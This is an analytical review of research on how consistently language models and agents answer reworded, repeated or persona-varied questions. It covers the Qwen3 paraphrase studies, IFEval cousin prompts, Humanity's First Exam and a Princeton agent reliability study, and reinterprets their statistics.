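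To recover this knowledge, they told models to write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but for some of them the main change was that they guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in incorrect ones, so the method did seem to help that model.

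### Mismatch rates by size and reasoning mode

The study's main results are for Qwen3 with reasoning off. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K in those results is 62.7%, which matches the appendix figure for the model without reasoning; with reasoning, it scored 84.0%. The appendix also has results for both modes by dataset. The table shows the mismatch rates, which measure how often the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer.

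| Dataset | Reasoning | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | off | 9.1% | 21.8% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA | on | 28.4% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 20.5% |
| TruthfulQA | off | 21.9% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| TruthfulQA | on | 20.0% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| GSM8K | off | 17.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
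| GSM8K | on | 12.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | off | 23.3% | 11.9% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| MATH-500 | on | 11.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Faghih and colleagues average the four datasets and conclude that larger models are more consistent and that reasoning improves consistency further. Without reasoning, the average falls from 18.0% at 0.6B to 9.2% at 14B, then stops falling (9.7% at 32B). Reasoning lowers it by 7 points at 1.7B, by less than a point at 14B and 32B, and not at all at 0.6B.

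The averages combine benchmarks on which reasoning had opposite effects. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, but raised it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. The relative improvement on MATH-500 is large but comes from few problems. Qwen3-32B had about nine mismatches without reasoning and three with it.

The results for the two modes also do not cover the same questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B has results for 388 questions with reasoning off and 275 with it on, probably because the study accepted a grade only when at least three of the four graders agreed, including both of OpenAI's models. Questions that split the graders may well be the ones on which a model's answers vary, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on TruthfulQA could come from leaving them out. The difference is smaller on GSM8K, where the 32B model has results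 for 970 questions in one mode and 967 in the other.

### Scale and the number of errors

On GSM8K without reasoning, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% at 0.6B to 4.1% at 32B. The error rate also fell, from 37.3% to 5.8%, and a model that is nearly always right cannot often switch between right and wrong. Qwen3-32B got 5.8% of the original problems wrong and 7.6% wrong by majority vote over the paraphrases, so its mismatch rate could not have been higher than 13.4%, even if those errors had fallen on different problems.

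This reasoning holds only if the mismatch rate counts changes between right and wrong answers, not changes from one wrong answer to another. The study's text implies this, and its other figures confirm it. For Qwen3-0.6B, the majority vote overturned 16.0% of the originally correct answers and corrected 20.6% of the originally wrong ones. The model originally answered 62.7% of the problems correctly and 37.3% incorrectly, so the weighted average of these rates is 17.7%, which matches the reported mismatch rate.

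The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published figures. The first is the mismatch rate divided by the error rate on the original wording. The second is a chance-corrected score that works like Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Its baseline is the mismatch rate expected if a model's original answer and its majority answer had their measured accuracies but were otherwise unrelated.

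| Qwen3 size, reasoning off | Errors on GSM8K | Mismatch rate | Mismatches per error | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.3% | 17.7% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 16.9% | 11.4% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 4B | 9.2% | 5.7% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 8B | 6.8% | 4.8% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 14B | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32B | 5.8% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The number of mismatches per error did not fall with model size. If anything, it rose, but this does not show that larger models are more erratic. By chance alone, a model that makes few errors would have about two mismatches per error, because when it gets one version of a question wrong, it usually gets the other right. The 0.6B model makes more errors, so chance would produce only about 1.3 mismatches per error.

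The chance-corrected score allows for this and hardly changes, from 0.63 to 0.67. The 32B model's figure is based on only about 40 mismatched problems, so a difference this small could easily be noise. Flawed paraphrases may also be lowering the larger models' scores. With the mismatch rates from the stricter GPT-5 check and the same error rates, there are about 0.50 mismatches per error at both ends of the range.

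A finer set of labels leads to a similar conclusion. Faghih and colleagues also report the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K problem lead to different answers, this time counting different wrong numbers as different answers. This probability was 0.42 at 0.6B and 0.11 at 32B. The average error rates over all the paraphrases were almost the same, at 41.7% and 11.1%, and the two measures were within 5% of each other at all six sizes. On this dataset, a Qwen3 model's accuracy is enough to predict how much its answers vary with wording.

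Consistency improves more with scale on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K. The chance-corrected score, computed over the three grades, rises from 0.63 at 0.6B to 0.77 at 14B, then falls to 0.74 at 32B. Changes in accuracy and abstention rates alone therefore don't explain the gain up to 14B. The difference between the benchmarks may arise because questions about misconceptions test whether a model gives a consistent view of a subject, while most of the variation in GSM8K comes from calculation errors, but the study doesn't test this.

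The same arithmetic also makes the benefit of reasoning look smaller. At 0.6B, reasoning cut the mismatch rate on GSM8K from 17.7% to 12.5%, but it cut errors by more than half, so the chance-corrected score fell from 0.63 to about 0.54. At 32B, reasoning raised the score from 0.67 to about 0.70. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised the score at the four smaller sizes and lowered it slightly at 14B and 32B.

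The lower mismatch rates are still just as useful to someone who relies on the model, even though the calculation shows that better accuracy can explain the whole improvement on GSM8K. When someone asks a word problem, the result is much less likely to depend on the phrasing with Qwen3-32B than with Qwen3-0.6B.

### Low mismatch rates from declining to answer

On SimpleQA, Llama-3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of 2.6%, against 13.9% for GPT-4.1. Llama declined 95.9% of the questions and answered 0.9% correctly, so it had few answers to change. Qwen-2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8% and declined 97.1% of the questions. On MATH-500, where declining is not a separate grade, Llama's mismatch rate was 22.0%.

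A model can also get a low mismatch rate by being wrong most of the time. GPT-4.1-mini answered 79.9% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly and declined only 4.4%. Its mismatch rate was 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1, which was right more than twice as often. The grading treats all incorrect answers alike, so giving a different wrong date for each wording of a question doesn't count as a change.

This explains the unusual result for Qwen3-0.6B. Without reasoning, it declined 90.3% of the SimpleQA questions and got none right, which gave it the lowest mismatch rate of the six sizes. With reasoning, it declined only 38.2% and answered 61.2% incorrectly, and its mismatch rate tripled. Because it now mixed declining with guessing instead of nearly always declining, rewording a question could change the result much more often.

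Qwen3-14B changed in the opposite direction. Reasoning raised the share of questions it declined from 24.8% to 60.0% and cut its incorrect answers from 70.2% to 36.8%, while its correct answers fell by less than 2 points. Most users would prefer the version with reasoning, but its mismatch rate was higher, 19.2% compared with 16.3% without it.

None of the Qwen3 models answered more than about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, so their mismatches are mostly switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, these switches account for about 13 points of the 15.0% mismatch rate, and changes to or from a correct answer account for only about 2. For GPT-4.1, changes to or from a correct answer account for about 9 of the 13.9 points, so similar mismatch rates reflect different behaviour in the two models.

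### Newer models from the same developer

The study includes three generations of OpenAI's main models, which allows a rough comparison by release date. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the mismatch rate fell from 21.8% to 13.9% on SimpleQA, from 16.5% to 9.1% on TruthfulQA, from 12.7% to 3.1% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 4.9% on MATH-500. Better accuracy does not explain all of this decline, because the chance-corrected score also rose from 0.58 to 0.73 on GSM8K and from 0.59 to 0.76 on SimpleQA. It rose slightly on TruthfulQA and did not improve on MATH-500.

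The two Llama models show no such trend. Llama-3.1 8B had a lower mismatch rate than Llama-3 8B on GSM8K but a higher one on TruthfulQA and MATH-500, where the rate rose from 12.1% to 22.0% on MATH-500. Accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 30% to 49%, which is close to the level that leaves the most room for variation. The model's improvement may therefore explain part of the higher mismatch rate.

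### Instructions that differ in small details

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a different kind of task. They began with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with formatting requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or output in a particular data format. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, they varied the requested word count in steps of ten and found that a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures.

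For the full test, they used a language model to write nine "cousin" prompts for each original, three of each kind:

- rephrasing: the request stays the same but the wording changes;
- distractor addition: the prompt gains an extra requirement that is compatible with the others, and the program still checks only the original ones;
- reconfiguration: a detail of the requirement changes, so that a blog post of "at least 400 words" becomes one of "around 450 words". If the requirement has no adjustable detail, the task changes instead.

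A second language model screened the prompts for contradictions and for requirements that the program could not check. It caught all but three of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts in tests. Dong and colleagues also corrected mistakes in IFEval itself, including a prompt that specified six asterisks but showed seven.

Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model meets the requirements of the original prompt and all nine of its cousin prompts. GPT-5 scored highest of the 46 models. It met the requirements of 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

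Only the rephrased prompts keep the original meaning. A request for around 450 words differs from a request for at least 400, so a model that fails the first and meets the second is not being inconsistent. The "around" requirement may be harder for it, as it was for Qwen3-8B in the pilot. Reliable@10 therefore partly measures whether a model can handle the hardest of ten related tasks. GPT-5 met the requirements of the original prompt and its three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, which suggests that wording alone causes a minor part of its 17.5-point loss.

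Repeating the original prompts helps separate the effect of changing a prompt from that of random sampling. Dong and colleagues gave four models each original prompt ten times, sampling at temperature 1. Llama-3.3 70B met the requirements on 92.1% of the prompts with greedy decoding and on 85.6% in all ten sampled runs, but its reliable@10 was only 71.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the three figures were 87.6%, 71.0% and 58.8%. Changing the prompt hurt all four models more than repeating it, even though sampling at temperature 1 allows considerable randomness.

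The losses were concentrated in certain requirements. When told to answer entirely in capital letters, six strong models succeeded 79.7% of the time on average, but passed all ten versions in only 38.7% of cases. For adding a title in a set format, the rates were 99.1% and 96.0%. The program did not measure the quality of the text, so a poorly written blog post of the right length would pass.

A model's relative drop, like its all-correct rate divided by its accuracy, depends partly on accuracy itself. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten prompts independently would pass all ten 66% of the time, while one with an 87.6% chance would do so 27% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B both did better than this because their failures clustered in the same cases, but some of the difference between their drops still follows from accuracy alone. Accuracy doesn't fully determine reliable@10,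 though, since Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models by accuracy and 7th by reliable@10.

### Release date, size and reasoning in instruction-following

Dong and colleagues found that newer models from the same developer generally scored higher. The clearest case is Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, which had a reliable@10 of 71.0%, compared with 57.1% for Llama-3.1 70B. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the gain must come from changes in training.

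Fine-tuning on additional cousin prompts could produce such a gain. In a further experiment, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 from 34.8% to above 45%, while fine-tuning on a general set of instructions lowered the score slightly. The additional prompts, like the test prompts, came from IFEval, and Dong and colleagues removed only those identical to a test prompt. The training prompts therefore closely resembled the test prompts, and the gain may not extend to other kinds of instruction.

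Larger models usually did better too, but Qwen3-14B had a higher reliable@10 than Qwen3-32B despite lower accuracy on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that a certain size is enough for high reliability. This one reversal is weak evidence for a threshold, although Faghih and colleagues also found no improvement in average mismatch from 14B to 32B. The differences they found between the two models were small. On GSM8K without reasoning, the 32B model had about 40 mismatches and the 14B model about 32.

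Reasoning models tended to score higher than others, but the highest-scoring open model, Llama-3.3 70B, is not a reasoning model. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Dong and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. More reasoning usually raised reliable@10, most clearly for GPT-5-mini. When they read the models' reasoning, they found passages where a model worked out what the user wanted and adapted its response. They think this makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

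Qwen3-32B, however, did worse with more reasoning. This matters for the comparison by size because Dong and colleagues ran models with reasoning on wherever they could. Qwen3-32B may have done worse than Qwen3-14B because its reasoning was ineffective on these tasks, not because extra parameters had stopped helping.

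## Repeated questions, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Humanity's First Exam in 2026

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early comparison of successive versions of one model on the same questions. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, and many readers concluded that OpenAI's best model had become much worse in three months.

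All 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the test had detected a change in the model's default answer and gave no evidence of lost ability.

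Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed list, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June version, which fits the criticism. Always giving the same answer would not produce a score of 84%, so the March version seems to have had some real success with that prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June version, which less often followed the instruction to think step by step. Either way, the change would have caused a problem for a developer whose software relied on the March version, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that such changes in behaviour can break products.

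The same problem occurs in milder form whenever most questions in a test have the same correct answer, because a model can appear both accurate and consistent by repeating that answer.

### Business hypotheses asked ten times

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues published a larger comparison in the *Rutgers Business Review*. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals, asked ChatGPT whether research supported each one, and repeated the question ten times in identical words. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The figures here come from The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*.

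The last column of the table is calculated. It shows how a program would score if it answered "supported" every time.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% | at least 76% |
| Consistency | 80.2% | 86.8% | 100% |
| All-correct rate, 10 runs | 66.3% | 72.9% | at least 76% |
| Unsupported hypotheses identified | 13.6% | 16.4% | 0% |

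The lower limit of 76% on the share of supported hypotheses follows from GPT-5 mini's accuracies, if these are averages over all answers. The model was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time on unsupported hypotheses. Even if it was right on every supported hypothesis, it could reach 80% overall only if these made up at least (0.80 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or 76%, of the set.

The program's accuracy would therefore be at most half a point below GPT-3.5's, and possibly above it, and at most 4 points below GPT-5 mini's. The program would also have a higher all-correct rate than either model. Cicek and colleagues adjusted for guessing by assuming that a guess has a 50% chance of being right, which turns an accuracy of 80% into 60%. GPT-5 mini's advantage over the program is much smaller than its advantage over such guessing.

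The consistency figures are probably the share of hypotheses that received ten identical answers. They don't fit an average rate of agreement between pairs of runs, which would be at least 81% for GPT-3.5 because 66.3% of the hypotheses had ten correct answers, while its consistency figure is 80.2%. If so, the model was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses in both years (the consistency minus the all-correct rate). The share with mixed answers fell from 19.8% to 13.2%, and the all-correct rate rose by the same 6.6 points.

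GPT-5 mini gave fewer mixed answers than GPT-3.5 but was consistently wrong just as often. Repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree would expose the mixed cases but miss the consistently wrong ones, about 100 of the 719.

Most of the improvement in accuracy also came from supported hypotheses. The unsupported ones make up at most 24% of the set, so the 2.8-point improvement on them accounts for at most 0.7 of the 3.5 points gained overall. GPT-5 mini still accepted 83.6% of the hypotheses that research had not supported. A stronger tendency to agree can't fully explain the improvement, since that alone would have made the model identify fewer unsupported hypotheses, and it identified slightly more.

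The newer model was therefore more consistent, mainly in giving the answer that both models already favoured. The cause can't be determined from this comparison, because only GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-5 mini may have seen more of the articles in training, since all were freely available. Cicek also cautioned that a published result doesn't settle whether a hypothesis is true, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

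### The same question from different people

Repeating a question in identical words doesn't show how answers vary with who asks it, which matters in practice. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different people. In November 2025, they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics. They repeated each request 100 times, each time with a description of a different fictional person, including details such as age, sex, education and occupation. The descriptions came from a large synthetic dataset that reflects the US population.

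Banyas and colleagues compared the answers by using a second model to convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed the cosine similarity between these lists, which is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The models' average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.86. xAI's Grok-4 scored highest, and several of the lightweight and mid-tier models scored lowest.

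A model might give two people different facts only because the facts it gives vary each time it is prompted. To measure this variation, Banyas and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times with the same person's description. They compared the names of people, places and organizations in the answers too, because two texts can be similar in overall meaning but cite different facts. They conclude that the description can affect the content of an answer as well as its style.

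A low score is not always a fault, because each topic has thousands of true facts, and a teacher and a truck driver may reasonably want different ones. The score also doesn't measure whether the facts are true, so a model that gave everyone the same five falsehoods would score very well. Banyas and colleagues use the mean as the pass mark, so some models will fall short even if they all become more consistent.

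The low scores of the lightweight models suggest that larger models are steadier, to the extent that product tiers reflect size. The evidence on release dates is weaker. Banyas and colleagues chose two or three models from each leading developer and tested them all at the same time, so their results give little evidence of how earlier models would have done. Grok-4's first place doesn't establish that newer models are generally steadier.

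### Errors hidden by faulty answer keys

Studies of correctness have a different problem once models become very accurate, because some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the test. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), researchers create a benchmark when models score below 50%, and scores then rise until they level off at around 90 to 95%. Researchers blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark, so developers have little reason to find out whether any of those errors are real failures.

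To separate the two, Vendrow and colleagues corrected samples from 15 older benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They tested several leading models on every question and inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a word problem that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

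Of 300 questions from GSM8K, the school word problems that Faghih and colleagues paraphrased, 26 were removed as faulty and one had its answer corrected. Of 600 questions about images, 352 were removed. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

Such errors make improvements in reliability look smaller than they are. Suppose an older model gets 10 of the 274 sound GSM8K questions wrong and a newer one gets one wrong, and both are also marked wrong on 13 of the 26 faulty questions. Their scores on the original 300 would be 92.3% and 95.3%, a gain of only three percentage points, even though the newer model made a tenth as many real errors.

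Models still made real mistakes on the corrected benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues tested models that were current in January 2025, and on most of the benchmarks, none of them answered every question correctly. In one question, somebody without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Asked whether "it" means the pen or the coffee, most of the models wrongly chose the pen. These included OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

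When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such a model would score well on run-to-run consistency because it repeats the same mistake.

This method of correction can miss faults, because nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with its answer key. The number of faults found is therefore a minimum. The samples are also too small to confirm very low failure rates. A model that answers all 274 GSM8K questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would have roughly a 6% chance of a perfect score.

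### How Humanity's First Exam works

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that combines easy questions with repeated attempts. Its 544 prompts cover 20 basic skills; some prompts use text alone and others include an image. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

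The researchers began with failures that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary exams, and sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill, which models could not have seen in training. Each new question had to meet three requirements:

- it tests a single skill, so that a failure shows what went wrong;
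- it is simple to explain, people can solve it without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd;
- at least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

This produced 321 questions, and the finished test uses 136 families of four prompts. Each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

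Kelly and colleagues' exam measures whether a model succeeds both on repeats of a prompt and on close variants of it. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes only the repeats. A variant with different objects can have a different answer and may be slightly harder. A failure on one prompt in a family of variants can therefore come from chance, from the wording or from a real gap in ability, as with the "cousin" prompts in Dong and colleagues' study of instructions.

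### What a perfect family requires

The main score is the all-correct rate for families, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4. The five best models had accuracies of 96% to 98%, and their family all-correct rates averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had a family any-correct rate of 100%.

The simplest reading that fits the scores is that a model must answer all four prompts correctly in each of four runs, for 16 correct answers per family. One attempt at each prompt cannot be the whole requirement. At 96% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.16 errors per four attempts, so at most 16% of families could contain an error and at least 84% would be perfect. Even if 96% is rounded up from 95.5%, the minimum is 82%, still above the lowest of the five scores.

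The next table gives the all-correct rate for a model with the same chance of success on every attempt.

| Accuracy | All correct in 4 attempts | All correct in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

When 16 correct answers were required, the leading models did considerably better than their accuracy alone would predict. A model with 98% accuracy would have perfect results on 72% of families if its errors were spread evenly over all the prompts, but even the fifth-best model achieved 80.5%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families.

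The models were able to answer questions in those families. The highest-scoring model got between 2% and 4% of its answers wrong, and these errors fell within about 7.6% of the families. So in the families where it failed at all, it probably still answered correctly at least half of the time. Testing each question only once mostly misses this kind of failure.

The 7.6% is the share of question families in which the best model failed at least once across repeated attempts and variants. The chance of an error on any single attempt at a single prompt is lower, between 2% and 4%. Rojas's statement that the best model still fails roughly one in 13 easy questions on repeated tries is therefore easy to misread.

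### Scores by model

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family all-correct rate, 92.4%. According to Rojas, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The top 12 models all had any-correct rates of 99.3% to 100%, so a test that counted only the best attempt would have shown almost no difference between them.

Kelly and colleagues give a slightly wider range, 98.5% to 100%, for a different selection of 12 models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. There are 136 families, so a model at 99.3% never succeeded on one family and a model at 98.5% never succeeded on two. The all-correct rate for these 12 models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

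The models differ less on a single question than that range suggests. As the table shows, a model that gives each answer correctly 90% of the time would get all 16 answers right for about 19% of families. The weakest of the 12 could therefore be right 90% of the time on any one attempt. Its low score matters much more to somebody who wants to automate thousands of easy decisions than to somebody who asks one question and can check the answer.

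Small differences near the top are also uncertain. If the 136 families are a random sample of all the families the researchers could have written, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. One wrong answer key would lower every model's score by 0.7 points, because no model could then get that family right. Vendrow and colleagues' concern about older benchmarks is more serious here, since a single fault spoils four prompts.

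The exam tests some skills with very few questions. It has 13 families on following restrictive instructions and eight on manipulating symbols by rule, but only three on arithmetic and two on cause and effect. A model's score on cause and effect therefore depends on eight prompts.

### Model tier and reasoning effort

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, divided into frontier models and quicker, cheaper "fast-tier" models. The gap between the family any-correct and all-correct rates ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Even the weaker models nearly always got a family right at least once, so most of this gap comes from differences in how regularly they succeed.

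The tiers are only a rough guide to reliability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. It reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. On Humanity's First Exam, Sol came second overall, ahead of every model from Google and Anthropic. The parameter counts have not been published, so these results cannot show how much reliability depends on size itself.

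Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning before answering improved results much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

This resembles the results for Qwen3, where reasoning made answers to mathematics problems more consistent when the problems were reworded but had mixed effects on questions about obscure facts. A likely explanation is that extra steps let a model catch a calculation error or notice an instruction it had overlooked. They help less if the model has misread the picture, because every later step then relies on the same wrong information. Kelly and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

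As Rojas notes, the published scores apply to particular reasoning settings, and a model can move up or down the ranking when its setting changes. A user who selects a faster setting to save money may get a less reliable model than the leaderboard suggests.

### Progress since the questions were chosen

Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but it gives no figures.

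The researchers were selecting their questions in May 2026, six months before the launch. They kept a question only if at least one of five then-current models answered it incorrectly. This makes the test harder for those five models than for any model released later, even one that is no more reliable.

Suppose two models each fail on 2% of easy questions, but on different ones. If the researchers build a test from the first model's failures, the second model will score much better on it. The actual selection was less one-sided, because it used five models and applied the rule to the original question in each family. Still, some of the progress Google reports would have appeared without any real improvement. How much depends on how many weaknesses the newer models share with the older ones.

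Chance also affected which questions were selected. The five models made a total of 20 attempts at each question, and a single error was enough for the question to qualify. If each attempt had a 5% chance of failing, the question had a 64% chance of qualifying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failing, it had an 18% chance. Some questions therefore entered the exam because of one unlucky attempt, and the model that failed would usually answer them correctly if it tried again.

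The selection may also have favoured OpenAI. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Google and Anthropic each had eight attempts at a question and OpenAI had four. If successive models from one developer tend to fail on similar questions, the exam contains more of the questions that Google's and Anthropic's newer models find difficult. This could have helped OpenAI's models take first and second place, although nobody has measured the effect.

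For the same reason, the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers discarded every question that the five models answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and questions like these may well be the great majority of the easy questions people ask. A model that fails at least once in 7.6% of the remaining families would probably fail less often in ordinary use.

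The clearest way to measure progress would be to run older and newer models on a set of easy questions chosen without reference to any model's mistakes. To keep the exam up to date, Google is instead inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, in a three-week competition that ends on 15 December 2026. These questions will again be hardest for the models available when they were chosen, so a future model's score will be comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% only if both models answer the same set.

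## Agents released over 24 months: the Princeton reliability study

The tests described so far mostly asked models for answers, which a user can check before acting on them, whereas an agent takes actions itself. An agent consists of a language model and a program called a scaffold, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a booking database. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. Each step is another point where two runs of the same task can diverge, and a mistake can result in a wrong refund or a cancelled flight.

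Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents' reliability had kept pace with their accuracy. They concluded that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their separate measures of reliability support this conclusion better than their overall score does, because part of the overall score rises automatically with accuracy.

### Fifteen models and two benchmarks

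The models include six from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. All the models used the same scaffold within each benchmark, and a different scaffold could produce different results.

The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant. The agent has to find facts on the web, read files or run code, and each task has one short correct answer. People typically solve more than 90% of the tasks. The second benchmark has 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

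Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged. They then disturbed the tasks in three ways:

- rewording: GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations;
- faults: a program interfered with 20% of tool calls, imitating time-outs, server errors and similar failures;
- format changes: the data that the agent received had new field names and formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

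The fault test is milder than it sounds because, in the published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a disturbed call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent sees an error in about 2% of its calls. In a run with 20 calls, it would have roughly a one in three chance of seeing an error.

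The rewording test may be harsher than intended, because the published protocol has no check that a new version keeps the original meaning. The only filtering removes formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters. In one of the study's examples, the original question asks for the most recent census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city, and asks for "recent census data" instead of the most recent census. In an example of a stronger rewording style, which the main results don't use, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags that the customer will have "with me", which could mean carry-on bags. Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases much more strictly and still found flawed ones.

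### Four dimensions and an overall score

The study groups its measures into four dimensions, which Rabanser and colleagues took from safety standards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same;
- robustness: the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers disturb the task, up to a maximum of 1;
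- predictability: whether the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task, matches its results;
- safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as the duty to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm the violation could do.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

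The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result of each task, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

Outcome consistency, the measure closest to what most users mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Similarity of actions, which makes up another ninth, matters to an auditor who has to trace what an agent did, but a passenger who gets the right ticket will hardly care in which order the agent looked things up. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measures is partly subjective, and they fixed the list before running the experiments to guard against bias.

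### Accuracy and the overall score

Accuracy rose steadily with release date on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the study's public dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

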